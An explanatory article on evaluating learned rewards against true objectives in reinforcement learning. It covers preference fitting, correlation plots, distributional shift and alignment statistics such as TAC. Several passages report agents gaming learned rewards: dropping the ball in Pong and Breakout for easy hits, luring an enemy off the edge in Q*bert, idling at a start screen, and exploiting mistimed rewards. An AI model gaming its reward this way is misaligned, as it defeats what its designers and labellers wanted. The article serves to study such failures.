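# Measuring whether a learned reward matches the true objective: correlation plots, distributional shift and the limits of learning-curve evidence

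## What does it mean for a learned reward to match the true objective?

Reinforcement learning is a machine learning method in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score called the reward. Some tasks, such as games with points, come with a score. For many others, nobody knows how to write the score down, or measuring it at every step is impractical. Researchers then fit a function to data about what people want, usually people's choices between examples of behaviour, and train the program on the function's output. The fitted function is a learned reward, and the score it stands in for is the true reward. People mean at least three different things when they ask whether the two match, and a learned reward can match in one sense but not in another.

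Suppose a four-legged robot in a physics simulator has to run forward as fast as possible. At every step, the simulator outputs the positions and speeds of the robot's parts (the state), and a policy, usually a neural network, sets the forces at the joints (the action). The ordered record of states and actions from one run is a trajectory. If the reward at each step is the distance covered in that step, the sum of rewards over the trajectory is the return, so 1,000 steps of one centimetre each give a return of 10 metres. Training gradually changes the policy so that its runs earn higher returns. Training with a learned reward is called reward-guided training. With a language model, the policy is the model, a trajectory is one written response, and the reward is typically a single score for the whole response.

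Running is easy to score because a simulator can measure distance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives harder examples, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where it isn't clear what function of a robot's sensors would score the task. Even specialists struggle to design good rewards. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the rewards they ended up with were sub-optimal.

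### Learning a reward from comparisons

The approach of Christiano and colleagues was to ask people which of two things they preferred. A contractor watches two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. A neural network assigns a reward to every step of each clip, and the fitting procedure adjusts the network until the summed rewards predict the contractors' choices. The link between sums and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise preferences. If R₁ and R₂ are the summed rewards of the two clips, then

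P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Suppose the network gives the first clip a total of 3 and the second a total of 2. The formula then gives a probability of 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or about 0.73, that the contractor picks the first clip. If the contractor did pick it, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the contractor picked the second, the penalty is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. Fitting the network means making the sum of these penalties small. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. People also make careless mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, which lowers the 0.73 to about 0.71 and caps predictions at 0.95.

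The formula uses only the difference R₁ − R₂. Adding 5 to both totals leaves the prediction at 0.73, so comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine the zero point of the reward. Doubling both totals, to 6 and 4, raises the prediction to 0.88, so the formula does depend on scale, but that scale reflects how consistently the labeller chooses and is unrelated to metres. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, treat the scale as arbitrary and regularly reset the rewards to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. They chose that standard deviation by experiment because training is very sensitive to it.

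Comparisons can also be between single states or whole trajectories instead of short clips. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows both, and uses the policy's own probability of producing each trajectory in place of the summed reward. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) start from a ranked list of demonstrations. For three simulated robots learning to move forward, they saved a policy at regular points in its training, recorded a run from each saved version, and ranked the runs from worst to best. They then cut random 50-step snippets from pairs of runs and fitted the reward with the Bradley-Terry formula, treating the snippet from the higher-ranked run as the preferred one. That label is sometimes wrong, since a good run can have bad moments, but the method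 turns a handful of demonstrations into thousands of training pairs.

The ranking can rule out rewards that demonstrations alone cannot. Older methods look for a reward that makes the demonstrations near-optimal, and a reward of zero everywhere trivially qualifies because it makes every behaviour optimal. A single pair of unequally ranked runs is enough to rule out the zero reward.

A reward can also be a piece of code. Eureka, a system built by Ma and colleagues, gives the language model GPT-4 the simulator's source code and a description of the task. GPT-4 then writes candidate reward functions in Python, 16 per round for five rounds. In each round, the system trains a policy on each working candidate and returns the most successful candidate to GPT-4 for revision, along with statistics from its training run. The data are the trained policies' scores rather than labeled clips, so the method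 needs a source for those scores.

### Fitness functions and the best reward to train on

That something is a fitness function: a measure of how well finished behaviour does the task. The name comes from evolution. In the methods that Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, survey, each candidate solution gets a fitness value from a run on the task, and selection keeps the better ones. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, applied the idea to rewards themselves. Fix a learning agent, a set of candidate rewards, a range of environments and a fitness function F. For each candidate r, let the agent spend a lifetime in a sampled environment, learning from r alone. The record of that lifetime is a history h, and F(h) is its fitness. The optimal reward is then

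r* = the candidate r with the highest average F(h).

The agent learns from the reward r, and F is used only to evaluate the result. The obvious candidate for r is F itself, delivered step by step. Singh, Lewis and colleagues call this the fitness-based reward in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that the optimal reward can never do worse than the fitness-based reward, because the fitness-based reward is one of the candidates. The 2009 experiments show that the optimal reward can do much better.

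An agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness goes up by one for every step on which it is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, 1.0 for being fed and thirsty, and 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty. The difference of 0.04 between the two hungry states acts as a small bonus for drinking, which the fitness function does not count. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one included some bonus of this kind. When the bonus was larger, agents were thirsty far less often but ate too little.

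In a companion experiment, food appeared inside closed boxes only after the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so no behaviour could raise fitness before then. The best reward penalised a hungry agent slightly less when a box was half-open (−0.01) than in other states (−0.05). Agents trained on it learned to open boxes during the first half of their lives and could eat as soon as food appeared. Agents trained on the fitness-based reward began to learn that opening boxes leads to food only then.

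These gains come from the agent's limits. With unlimited experience, the learning algorithm would find the best policy for whatever reward it had, but the agent's lifetime is finite. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis make the general point that when an agent has a limited ability to reach its goals, the designer can benefit from giving it goals that differ from the designer's own.

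Ma and colleagues adopt this framework as the "reward design problem". Its four parts are a model of the world, a space of possible rewards, a learning algorithm that turns a reward into a policy, and a fitness function F that the designer can query only by submitting a policy and receiving a score. The aim is to find a reward whose trained policy scores highest on F. For the four-legged robot, F is the distance gained. For a pair of robot hands opening scissors, F is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, which measures success well but is hard to learn from because a policy that has never succeeded gets no information about what to change. Reward shaping addresses this problem by adding intermediate rewards that guide learning. Ma and colleagues therefore include a baseline that trains directly on F, and on their nine tasks from one robot simulator they report Eureka's results on a scale where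 zero means no better than that baseline. Eureka's rewards outperformed human experts' rewards on 83% of 29 tasks, though many correlated only weakly with the experts' versions.

So a reward that differs from the fitness function is not thereby a bad reward, which complicates any test that simply compares the two.

### Three senses of "match"

In the strictest sense, a learned reward matches the true one if its values equal the true values multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Comparisons don't determine the constant anyway, and when every run has the same length, neither the multiplier nor the constant affects which behaviour is best. When runs vary in length, the constant can change which behaviour is best. Suppose the true reward is distance travelled in metres, a run ends when the robot falls, and the learned reward is the true reward minus 1 at each step. A good run that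 covers 10 metres in 100 steps now returns −90, while falling over after five steps returns about −5, so training on the learned reward would teach the robot to fall.

In a looser sense, the learned reward matches the true reward if both rank trajectories, or policies, in the same order. Christiano and colleagues use a version of this sense. They say a reward generates a person's preferences if the person prefers whichever of two clips has the higher total reward, regardless of the size of the difference.

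In the remaining sense, a learned reward matches the true objective if a policy trained on it scores well on the true reward. The gap between that policy's score and the score of the best available policy is the regret. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar sense when they call a reward aligned if maximising it leads to maximising the agent's fitness. Training may stop well short of a maximum, so a reward that is aligned in their sense can still produce a poor policy.

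An invented example shows the three coming apart. The running robot has four possible outcomes, and two learned rewards score them as follows.

| Outcome of a run | True return (metres) | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Crawls | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Walks | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Runs | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Average when it tries to run (60% runs, 40% falls) | 6 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

Reward A puts the four outcomes in the right order, but this robot falls in 40% of its attempts to run. Trying to run is still the best policy, averaging 6 metres against 5 for walking. Under Reward A, however, trying to run averages 1.8 against 2 for walking, so successful training on A produces a robot that walks, with a regret of 1 metre. This happens because A shrinks the gap between walking and running, which a ranking of individual outcomes would not reveal.

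Reward B misorders three of the six pairs of outcomes, and even ranks falling above walking. Yet trying to run still gets the highest average reward under B, so training on B leads to the best policy and a regret of zero. Another reward could match the true one exactly on all four outcomes but give 20 for rocking on the spot, a motion that never occurred in the data. It would pass any check on those outcomes, but a policy that discovered rocking would go nowhere. This failure comes from distributional shift, the difference between the trajectories in the data and those the reward later scores.

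An agent can learn poorly even from a correct reward. In the food-and-water world, rewards that give a positive amount for each step without hunger and zero otherwise match the fitness function up to scale, but even the best of them did very poorly. Singh and colleagues think this is because such a reward can never be negative. The agent starts with estimates near zero for every action, so a small negative reward makes the actions it has tried look worse than the ones it hasn't, and it explores. Subtracting a small constant from the reward therefore changes how the agent learns, although it doesn't change the best policy in a world without separate episodes.

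### Where there is a true reward to compare with

People want learned rewards for tasks that have no true reward, so researchers can't measure how well the two match on those tasks. Christiano and colleagues say that in such cases they can only have a person judge whether the behaviour fits the goal. Researchers therefore test their methods on tasks that do have a true reward, which they hide from the agent.

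Video games are the classic example of a task where the true reward is known. Ibarz and colleagues chose Atari games partly because the game score allows an objective evaluation, and partly because it can replace the human labeller. In most of their experiments, a program with access to the score picked the better clip, so they could run far more experiments than they could have with contractors. Physics simulators can also provide a true reward. On simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues compared training on 700 human judgements with training on 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic ones, and with training on the real reward. On some tasks human feedback beat the real reward, possibly because the contractors' preferences gave a better-shaped signal. In the food-and-water world, too, a reward that differed from the true objective worked better, but it came from a search over rewards rather than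 from people. For language models, some questions come with an answer key, so a program can mark a response to a mathematics problem right or wrong.

A score such as forward speed is the true objective only because researchers define it that way, and it may still miss what people want. Ma and colleagues trained one simulated humanoid with the reward that scored highest on forward speed, and another with a reward that GPT-4 had revised in response to a person's written comments about the humanoid's gait. The second ran slightly slower, but a large majority of the 20 people who compared videos of the two preferred it.

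Most writing tasks have neither a score nor an answer key. For these, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. It had 6 billion parameters and came from earlier work with human labels. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, each pair to the same prompt, always marking the response it scored higher as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models. Because the zero point is arbitrary here too, they shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

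Tracking the true score throughout training takes a great many labels. Human labels are expensive, while a gold model can score any response at any moment. But an experiment that uses a gold model measures agreement with that model, whose errors about human preferences count as correct answers.

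## How are learned and true rewards compared in a scatter plot?

When a test setting supplies the true reward, researchers can score the same behaviour with both rewards and plot one result against the other. Each dot represents one stretch of behaviour, with its true return on the horizontal axis and its return under the learned reward on the vertical axis. If the two rewards match in the strictest sense, differing only in scale and zero point, the dots for stretches of equal length fall on a rising straight line. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues plotted rewards for nine Atari games this way and treated a straight line as perfect alignment.

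Whoever makes the plot has to choose which trajectories to score, how many steps to sum for each point, how to put the two returns on one scale, and which reward to treat as the true one. Any of these choices can make the same learned reward look better or worse.

### Choosing the trajectories

A scatter plot can only show errors on recorded behaviour. If a researcher plots only the runs used to fit the reward, a strong correlation shows little more than that the fitting worked.

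Brown and colleagues needed a harder test in 2019 because they hoped that T-REX, their method of fitting a reward to ranked runs, would produce policies better than any demonstration. For the three robots whose rewards they plotted, they deliberately used only the worst runs as demonstrations, 9 for two of the robots and 12 for the third. Their "extrapolation plots" show these demonstrations in one colour and runs not used to fit the reward in another, including some much better than the best demonstration. A solid line covers the range of the demonstrations, and a dashed line extends it upwards. Dots close to the dashed line mean that the reward still tracks true performance beyond that range.

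*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) includes a similar plot for D-REX, a method that needs no human rankings. D-REX trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, makes it act at random some fraction of the time, and assumes that more randomness means worse behaviour. On the simulated robots, 20 levels of randomness with five runs each gave 100 ranked runs. The plot shows these noisy runs, the original demonstrations, and held-out runs from policies trained on the true reward for longer than the demonstrator. On most tasks, the true and predicted returns correlated fairly strongly.

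Held-out runs like these test the reward on better play than it has seen, but the play still comes from policies that learned from the true reward. A policy that learns from the fitted reward may behave very differently. In early versions of D-REX, the learned reward was often slightly positive just for staying alive, and some policies stayed at a game's start screen, accumulating reward. A scatter plot made only from runs of actual play would have had no point for this behavior. To deal with it, the researchers added four recordings of an agent doing nothing to each game's data and ranked them below everything else.

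Ibarz and colleagues took their trajectories from the policy trained on the learned reward, so their plots cover behaviour that the reward had encouraged. They trained the policy and the reward together with the full 6,800 labels, then fixed both and compared the learned and true returns. But they did this only after successful training. They used the most successful run for rewards fitted to synthetic labels from the game score, and the only run they had for rewards fitted to human labels.

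Picking the best run matters because a badly aligned reward tends to produce an agent that plays badly. If a third of training runs produced a badly aligned reward and those runs always scored lower in the game, the best of three runs would have a bad reward only when all three did, which is one time in 27. The plots for synthetic labels therefore show how good the alignment can be when training goes well, but not how often that happens. The selection also favors synthetic labels in the comparison with human labels, which had only one run. Unlike the human-label rewards, the synthetic-label rewards also learned from automatically generated pairs that ranked a human expert's demonstration above a clip of the agent's early play.

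The spread of quality among the plotted trajectories also affects the correlation. The robot demonstrations for T-REX came from a policy at many stages of its training, so even a reward that could do little more than distinguish poor runs from good ones might show a fairly strong correlation. Late in training, the reward must also distinguish between runs by the same competent policy, which is harder.

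### Adding up the rewards

A dot can represent a single step, a short segment or a whole episode. Ibarz and colleagues made two versions of each plot. One sums rewards over 25 steps, the length of the clips that the labellers compared, and the other sums them over 1,000 steps, a little over a minute of play.

In Enduro, a racing game, the rewards learned from synthetic and human labels both aligned well with the score, especially over 1,000 steps. In Q*bert, the player hops between tiles and changes their colour. Over 25 steps, the reward learned from human labels missed fine distinctions, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, while the reward learned from synthetic labels captured them. Over 1,000 steps these distinctions hardly mattered, and both rewards aligned well with the score. A similar pattern appeared in Hero, a maze game.

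Longer sums can look better partly because they hide differences in timing. Suppose the game awards points at step 26, but the learned reward arrives at step 24. If the plot uses 25-step segments, the first segment has only a learned reward and the second has only a true one, so both dots are off the line. Over 1,000 steps, both rewards fall in the same total and the error disappears.

Other errors don't cancel this way. If the learned reward is slightly too high at each step of some behavior, the total error grows for as long as the agent continues it. Random errors partly cancel, but so do random differences in the true reward, so the correlation in the plot improves only if some long stretches are consistently better than others.

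A learned reward can therefore look accurate in a plot over 1,000 steps and still have serious errors over 25, which matter because a policy trains on the reward step by step. Ibarz and colleagues thought the looser short-term alignment made their learned rewards exploitable in games where an agent can benefit from badly timed rewards. When they trained new agents on frozen versions of the learned rewards, the agents exploited some of them.

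The game's scoring also affects the plot. Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye award points so rarely that many pairs of clips contain none, which leaves little to learn a reward from. On a 25-step plot, all the clips without points sit in one column at a true reward of zero, even if their learned rewards vary widely. In games with very unequal prizes, a labeller who prefers 11 points to 10 gives the same answer as one who prefers 100 to 10. The learned reward may therefore put the clips in the right order but space them wrongly, so that the points follow a curve instead of a straight line. The learned reward can match the true spacing only if the data include comparisons with clips of intermediate value.

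The plot can also show a strong correlation when the learned reward fits the labels poorly. The Enduro reward seemed the worst of the nine by training loss, which was more than four times the lowest achievable. Enduro awards points continuously according to the car's speed, so two nearly identical clips may differ by a single point, and the synthetic labeller still labels one as better. The learned reward couldn't distinguish many of these pairs, but it did reflect events that lose a lot of points, such as crashes. That was enough for it to correlate highly with the score and train an agent that drove well.

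When each point in the scatter plot is a whole episode, episode length affects the correlation. For example, a reward that gives 1 per step and ignores everything else will have returns that rise with the true score in any game where better players last longer. The plot will look informative even though the reward contains no information about how to play.

### Putting both returns on one scale

Since a learned reward has an arbitrary zero point and scale, raw returns might run from −3 to 1 on one axis and from 2 to 10 on the other. For both T-REX and D-REX, the researchers rescaled the predicted returns to the same range as the true ones. A simple way to do this is

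rescaled return = lowest true return + (predicted return − lowest prediction) × (true range / predicted range).

Suppose the running robot from earlier crawls 2 metres, walks 5 metres and runs 10 metres, and the learned returns are −3, 0 and 1. The true returns span 8 metres and the learned returns span 4 units, so each learned unit becomes 2 metres. The rescaled returns are 2, 8 and 10. The learned reward therefore overrates walking, placing it at 8 metres instead of 5.

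This rescaling shifts and stretches the cloud of dots without changing its shape, so it can't turn a curve into a line. It always makes the two axes cover the same range, here 2 to 10, however bad the learned reward is, so matching ranges are no evidence of accuracy. A single extreme prediction can also squash the other dots together. Because the formula uses the true returns of the plotted runs, researchers can't apply it to a task that has no true reward.

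A plot of raw returns may also show a slightly different reward from the one that trains the policy. In the Atari experiments with T-REX, Brown and colleagues passed each predicted reward through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, before giving it to the policy. Raw rewards of 3 and 6 become about 0.95 and 0.998, so a large difference in raw reward almost disappears in training. The simulated robots trained on the average of five reward networks plus a standard penalty for large joint forces. A plot has to include such changes to fairly test the reward the policy learned from.

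### What goes on the true axis

Even in Atari, where the game keeps score, someone has to decide what the horizontal axis should measure, because the labeller may want something other than points. This is partly why, in Ibarz and colleagues' plots for Montezuma's Revenge, the reward learned from synthetic labels aligned with the score but the reward learned from human labels did not. The labeller penalised the agent for dying, which loses no points in that game, and the resulting policy was passive. In Pong and Breakout, the labellers valued hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes gained by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart.

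These are failures when measured against the game score, but some of the scatter might disappear if the learned reward were compared with what the labellers wanted. That would not excuse an agent that drops the ball on purpose, which no labeller wanted. Labelling mistakes also contributed. The human labellers gave wrong answers between 5% and 10% of the time, which did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. Synthetic labels were a useful comparison because they came from a program that reads the score, so they contained no personal preferences or mistakes. Since these labels generally produced well-aligned rewards, the researchers could rule out the fitting procedure as the main cause of poor play.

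In 2023 Ma and colleagues used human-written rewards as the reference, rather than the true reward, to test whether Eureka merely reproduced rewards that experts had already written. They gathered every transition, or step from one state to the next, from a policy's training run on a generated reward, and scored each with both the generated reward and the human-written one. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the dots follow a straight line, with negative values for a falling line. They plotted each generated reward's correlation against how well the trained policy did on the task.

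The correlations were mostly weak, and on average they were lower on harder tasks. The researchers suggested that human-written rewards are further from optimal on those tasks, which leaves more room for a different, better reward. Some rewards had negative correlations but still scored higher than the human reward. Task scores are scaled so that training directly on the fitness function gets 0 and the human reward gets 1. One reward for a robot hand turning an object had a correlation of −0.26 and a score of 1.45, and another for an arm opening a cabinet drawer had a correlation of −0.30 and a score of 11.98.

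The code for the drawer reward adds one term for bringing the gripper near the handle, another for closing the fingers on it, and a third equal to exp(20 × opening). Neither of the first two terms can exceed 1. The third is 1 when the drawer is shut and about 2,400 at an opening of 0.39, where the task counts as solved. A scatter plot of such a steep reward against one that rises more evenly is unlikely to form a straight line, however good either reward is.

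A human-written reward is only an attempt to get a good policy, so a low correlation with it shows that the generated reward is different, but not that it is worse. A low correlation is evidence against a reward only if the reference is the true reward or the fitness function.

Each dot should cover enough steps for the value of the true objective to change. In the drawer task, the fitness function stays at 0 until the drawer is open far enough, so any reward shaped to help the arm find the handle will disagree with it on many individual steps.

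### Does a straighter line mean a better policy?

The T-REX experiments on eight Atari games allow a rough comparison between reward plots and policy performance, since Brown and colleagues plotted each learned reward and trained policies on it. They judged the extrapolation accurate in five games and saw less correlation in the other three. Each score below is the best average from three training runs, measured by the game's own scoring.

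| Game | Match on the plot | Best demonstration | Policy trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Accurate | 1,332 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | Accurate | 32 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | Accurate | 84 | 586.8 |
| Seaquest | Accurate | 600 | 747.3 |
| Space Invaders | Accurate | 600 | 1,032.5 |
| Pong | Weak | −6 | −2.0 |
| Q*bert | Weak | 800 | 32,345.8 |
| Hero | Weak | 13,235 | 0 |

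In all five cases where the plot was accurate, the policy beat the best demonstration. This is encouraging, although the demonstrations were poor and the scores come from the best of three runs. Where the plots were weak, results varied widely. The Hero policy scored nothing, while the Q*bert policy scored about 40 times as much as the best demonstration. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner, and the policy still lost, but by less than the demonstrator had.

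The Q*bert policy had learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the playing area. This never happened in the demonstrations, so their dots could not show how the learned reward would treat the trick, and the high score is not evidence that the reward captured the game's objective. When the researchers refitted the reward to rankings by online workers, who put only 75.9% of pairs in the right order, the Q*bert score roughly doubled, to 66,082.

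The later work on D-REX makes the Q*bert result look even less like a success for reward learning. Brown and colleagues worried that their rewards might be little more than a bonus for staying alive, since the sigmoid makes every step's reward positive, so they also trained agents on a constant reward of 1 per step. In Q*bert, these agents averaged 17,073.75 points, against 22,543.8 for D-REX and 850 for the best demonstration. A constant reward, with no learning, was therefore enough to get about three-quarters of the D-REX score. It also scored higher than D-REX in Pong, though both lost. In Enduro and Seaquest, it scored only 0 and 1, because an agent can prolong those games indefinitely by doing nothing. D-REX scored 247.9 and 801 in those games, so its learned reward must have contributed more than a survival bonus.

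The results from Hero and Q*bert make a weak correlation between learned and true rewards hard to interpret. It can be a sign that training will fail, as it was in Hero, but a policy trained on a bad reward may still score well if the game has an easy source of points.

Ant, a four-legged simulated robot, provides poor evidence of a causal link between a weak correlation and a policy that does worse than its demonstrations. Brown and colleagues saw a weaker correlation for Ant than for their other two robots and linked it to such a policy, but the two results came from different rewards. The plotted reward was fitted to the 12 worst runs, and the policy trained from those runs travelled 4.93 units, against 1.56 for the best of them. The policy that did worse than its demonstrations used a reward fitted to the 40 worst runs. It travelled 7.34 units, while its best demonstration travelled 54.64.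 Training on the true reward got the robot to 182.23 units, much further than either policy.

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, examined the link between correlation and training more systematically. They simulated six kinds of feedback:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons between two segments
- demonstrations by an expert policy
- corrections, in which the expert improves on a segment
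- descriptions, which assign a value to a group of similar states and actions
- preferences between two such groups

The segments for each environment came from 20 saved versions of each of several expert policies. A reward was fitted to each kind of feedback, and its correlation with the true reward was measured on separate validation data. New policies were then trained on the fitted rewards. The correlation analysis covered six robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator and used five separate feedback datasets to average out random variation in the sampling.

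Most kinds of feedback produced rewards that correlated highly with the true reward. The exceptions were demonstrations and corrections, whose labels depend on what the expert did rather than directly on the true reward. However, Metz and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a reward's correlation and the score of the policy trained on it. In Ant, the correlations were high, but the policies scored well below those trained on the true reward. In Humanoid, the correlations were lower than for the other robots, but the policies still came close to the expert, particularly with demonstration feedback.

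The use of demonstrations may explain the Humanoid result. The learned reward was trained on pairs in which an expert's run was ranked above a run of random behaviour. A reward can fit such pairs by giving high values to anything that looks expert and low values to random behaviour, without sensibly ordering the mediocre behaviour in between. It would then correlate poorly with the true reward on varied segments, but maximising it could still lead a policy towards the expert's behaviour.

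Adding more errors to the feedback generally lowered the correlation between the learned and true rewards further, most of all for ratings and comparisons. But a moderate number of errors sometimes improved the trained policy, especially with corrections. The researchers suspect that errors make the learned reward less likely to separate nearly identical segments, so it mainly distinguishes pairs that clearly differ.

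These results are much stronger evidence than a handful of Atari plots that a high correlation doesn't guarantee a good policy, but they give less support to the claim that correlation is useless for choosing between rewards on a single task. Metz and colleagues plotted different robots together by expressing each policy's score as a fraction of the expert's, but robots differ in how accurate a reward they need. If a crude reward is enough to train Humanoid but not Ant, pooling the two can hide a relationship that holds for each robot separately.

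## Which statistic should summarise the comparison?

Researchers comparing dozens of learned rewards need a number for each one instead of a plot. They usually compute a correlation coefficient, but each type of coefficient doesn't capture some differences between two rewards. Some of these differences have no effect on the trained policy, while others change it completely.

### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

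For the Pearson correlation, let x be the true return of a trajectory, y its learned return, and x̄ and ȳ the averages over the plotted trajectories. Then

ρ = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²).

Pearson's ρ doesn't change if every learned return is multiplied by the same positive number or has the same constant added to it. That suits learned rewards, since their scale and zero point are arbitrary. Stretching some gaps between returns more than others usually changes ρ, even if the trajectories stay in the same order.

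Spearman's correlation and Kendall's tau both depend only on how the two rewards order the trajectories. Spearman's correlation replaces each return with its rank, with 1 for the lowest, and applies the Pearson formula to the ranks, so it equals 1 when the points on the plot lie on a rising curve. Kendall's tau compares pairs of trajectories. A pair is concordant if both rewards rank the same trajectory higher, and discordant if they disagree. Without ties, tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. This is pairwise accuracy on a different scale, so a reward that orders 75% of pairs correctly has a tau of 0.5.

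The four outcomes for the running robot from earlier had true returns of 0, 2, 5 and 10 metres. Reward A gave them 0, 1, 2 and 3, and Reward B gave them 2, 1, 0 and 3.

| | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Policy that training produces | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | Walks | 1 metre |
| Reward B | 0.39 | 0.2 | 0 | Tries to run | 0 |

Reward A scores higher on all three coefficients, but Reward B trains the better policy. The problem with A is that its rewards for walking and running are too close together. This small gap has no effect on the rank coefficients and lowers the Pearson correlation only to 0.98.

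An order-preserving change to the runs' total returns leaves a rank coefficient unchanged, but the same kind of change to the reward at each step can alter it. For example, if one run has step rewards of 3 and 0 and another has 1 and 1, the first has the higher return, 3 against 2. Taking the square root of each step's reward keeps the step rewards in order, but the returns become 1.73 and 2, so the second run ranks higher. The sigmoid that Brown and colleagues applied to each step's reward can reorder runs in the same way.

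### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

All of these coefficients need a true return for each trajectory, which most real tasks don't have. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, replaced the true return with a person's ranking. The person compares some examples of behaviour, the reward orders the same examples by return, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) measures the agreement:

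TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

Kendall's tau-b, the version of tau that allows for ties, is calculated from the number of concordant pairs (P), discordant pairs (Q), pairs tied only under the reward (X₀) and pairs tied only in the person's ranking (Y₀). It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The person doesn't have to compare every pair, and the ranking can come from a second reward instead of a person.

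Ties can lower tau-b considerably. If eight of ten clips from a game score no points and the other two have different nonzero scores, 28 of the 45 pairs are tied in the true score. A learned reward that gives every clip a different value and orders the other 17 pairs correctly has a tau-b of 17 / √(17 × 45), or 0.61. In games like Montezuma's Revenge, where most clips score nothing, a learned reward can therefore have a middling TAC even if it orders every untied pair correctly.

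TAC can also compare probability distributions over trajectories, so it can detect some of the spacing errors that a ranking of single runs misses. In a driving example from Muslimani and colleagues, a reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A person would rank these outcomes in the same order, so TAC over the three is 1. If we add a gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash, its average return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, but the person would rather stay parked. One of the six pairs is now discordant, and TAC falls to (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. A crash penalty larger than 90 would make the reward's order match the person's again.

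Adding the robot's attempt to run to the earlier table has a similar effect. Reward A now gets one of ten pairs wrong, for a TAC of 0.8, while B gets three wrong, for a TAC of 0.4. A still scores higher, even though its one mistake decides the policy, because TAC gives every pair equal weight.

In 2025 the researchers tested whether TAC helps people choose between rewards. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners worked with a small version of the food-and-water world of Singh and colleagues. They reviewed 12 ranked trajectories and then picked the better of two reward functions, several times. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they had only the reward functions and the ranked trajectories, and 93% of the time when they also had TAC scores. With the scores, their average rating of the mental workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale.

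Choosing the reward with the higher TAC would have worked well in this study, so higher scores did tend to go with better policies. But the ranking came from the task's own measure of success, the number of steps without hunger, rather than from a person's own preferences. The researchers also selected pairs of rewards that were hard to judge by eye, so the results are a poor guide to how often TAC picks the better of two ordinary rewards.

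Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Another 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. Everyone could see the returns their current weights gave to 15 labelled pairs of trajectories, and six people also saw the TAC score. Agents trained on the TAC group's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, against 20% for the other group. The standard errors were about 20 percentage points in each group, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

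The participants with TAC still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, which led the researchers to have a program maximise TAC directly. TAC itself is unsuitable for this because it jumps whenever a pair changes order and is flat in between. Their replacement, Soft-TAC, is the average over all labelled pairs of

y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the learned returns of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 otherwise. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. As α grows, each term approaches 1 for a correctly ordered pair and −1 for a wrongly ordered one, and Soft-TAC approaches TAC.

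Soft-TAC treats large errors differently from the usual Bradley-Terry loss. If the learned reward scores the trajectory labelled worse 5 units above the other, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to that difference has a magnitude of 0.99, close to its maximum of 1. With α = 1, the Soft-TAC gradient has a magnitude of 0.0002, so the pair has almost no effect on training. This is helpful if the label was a mistake and harmful otherwise.

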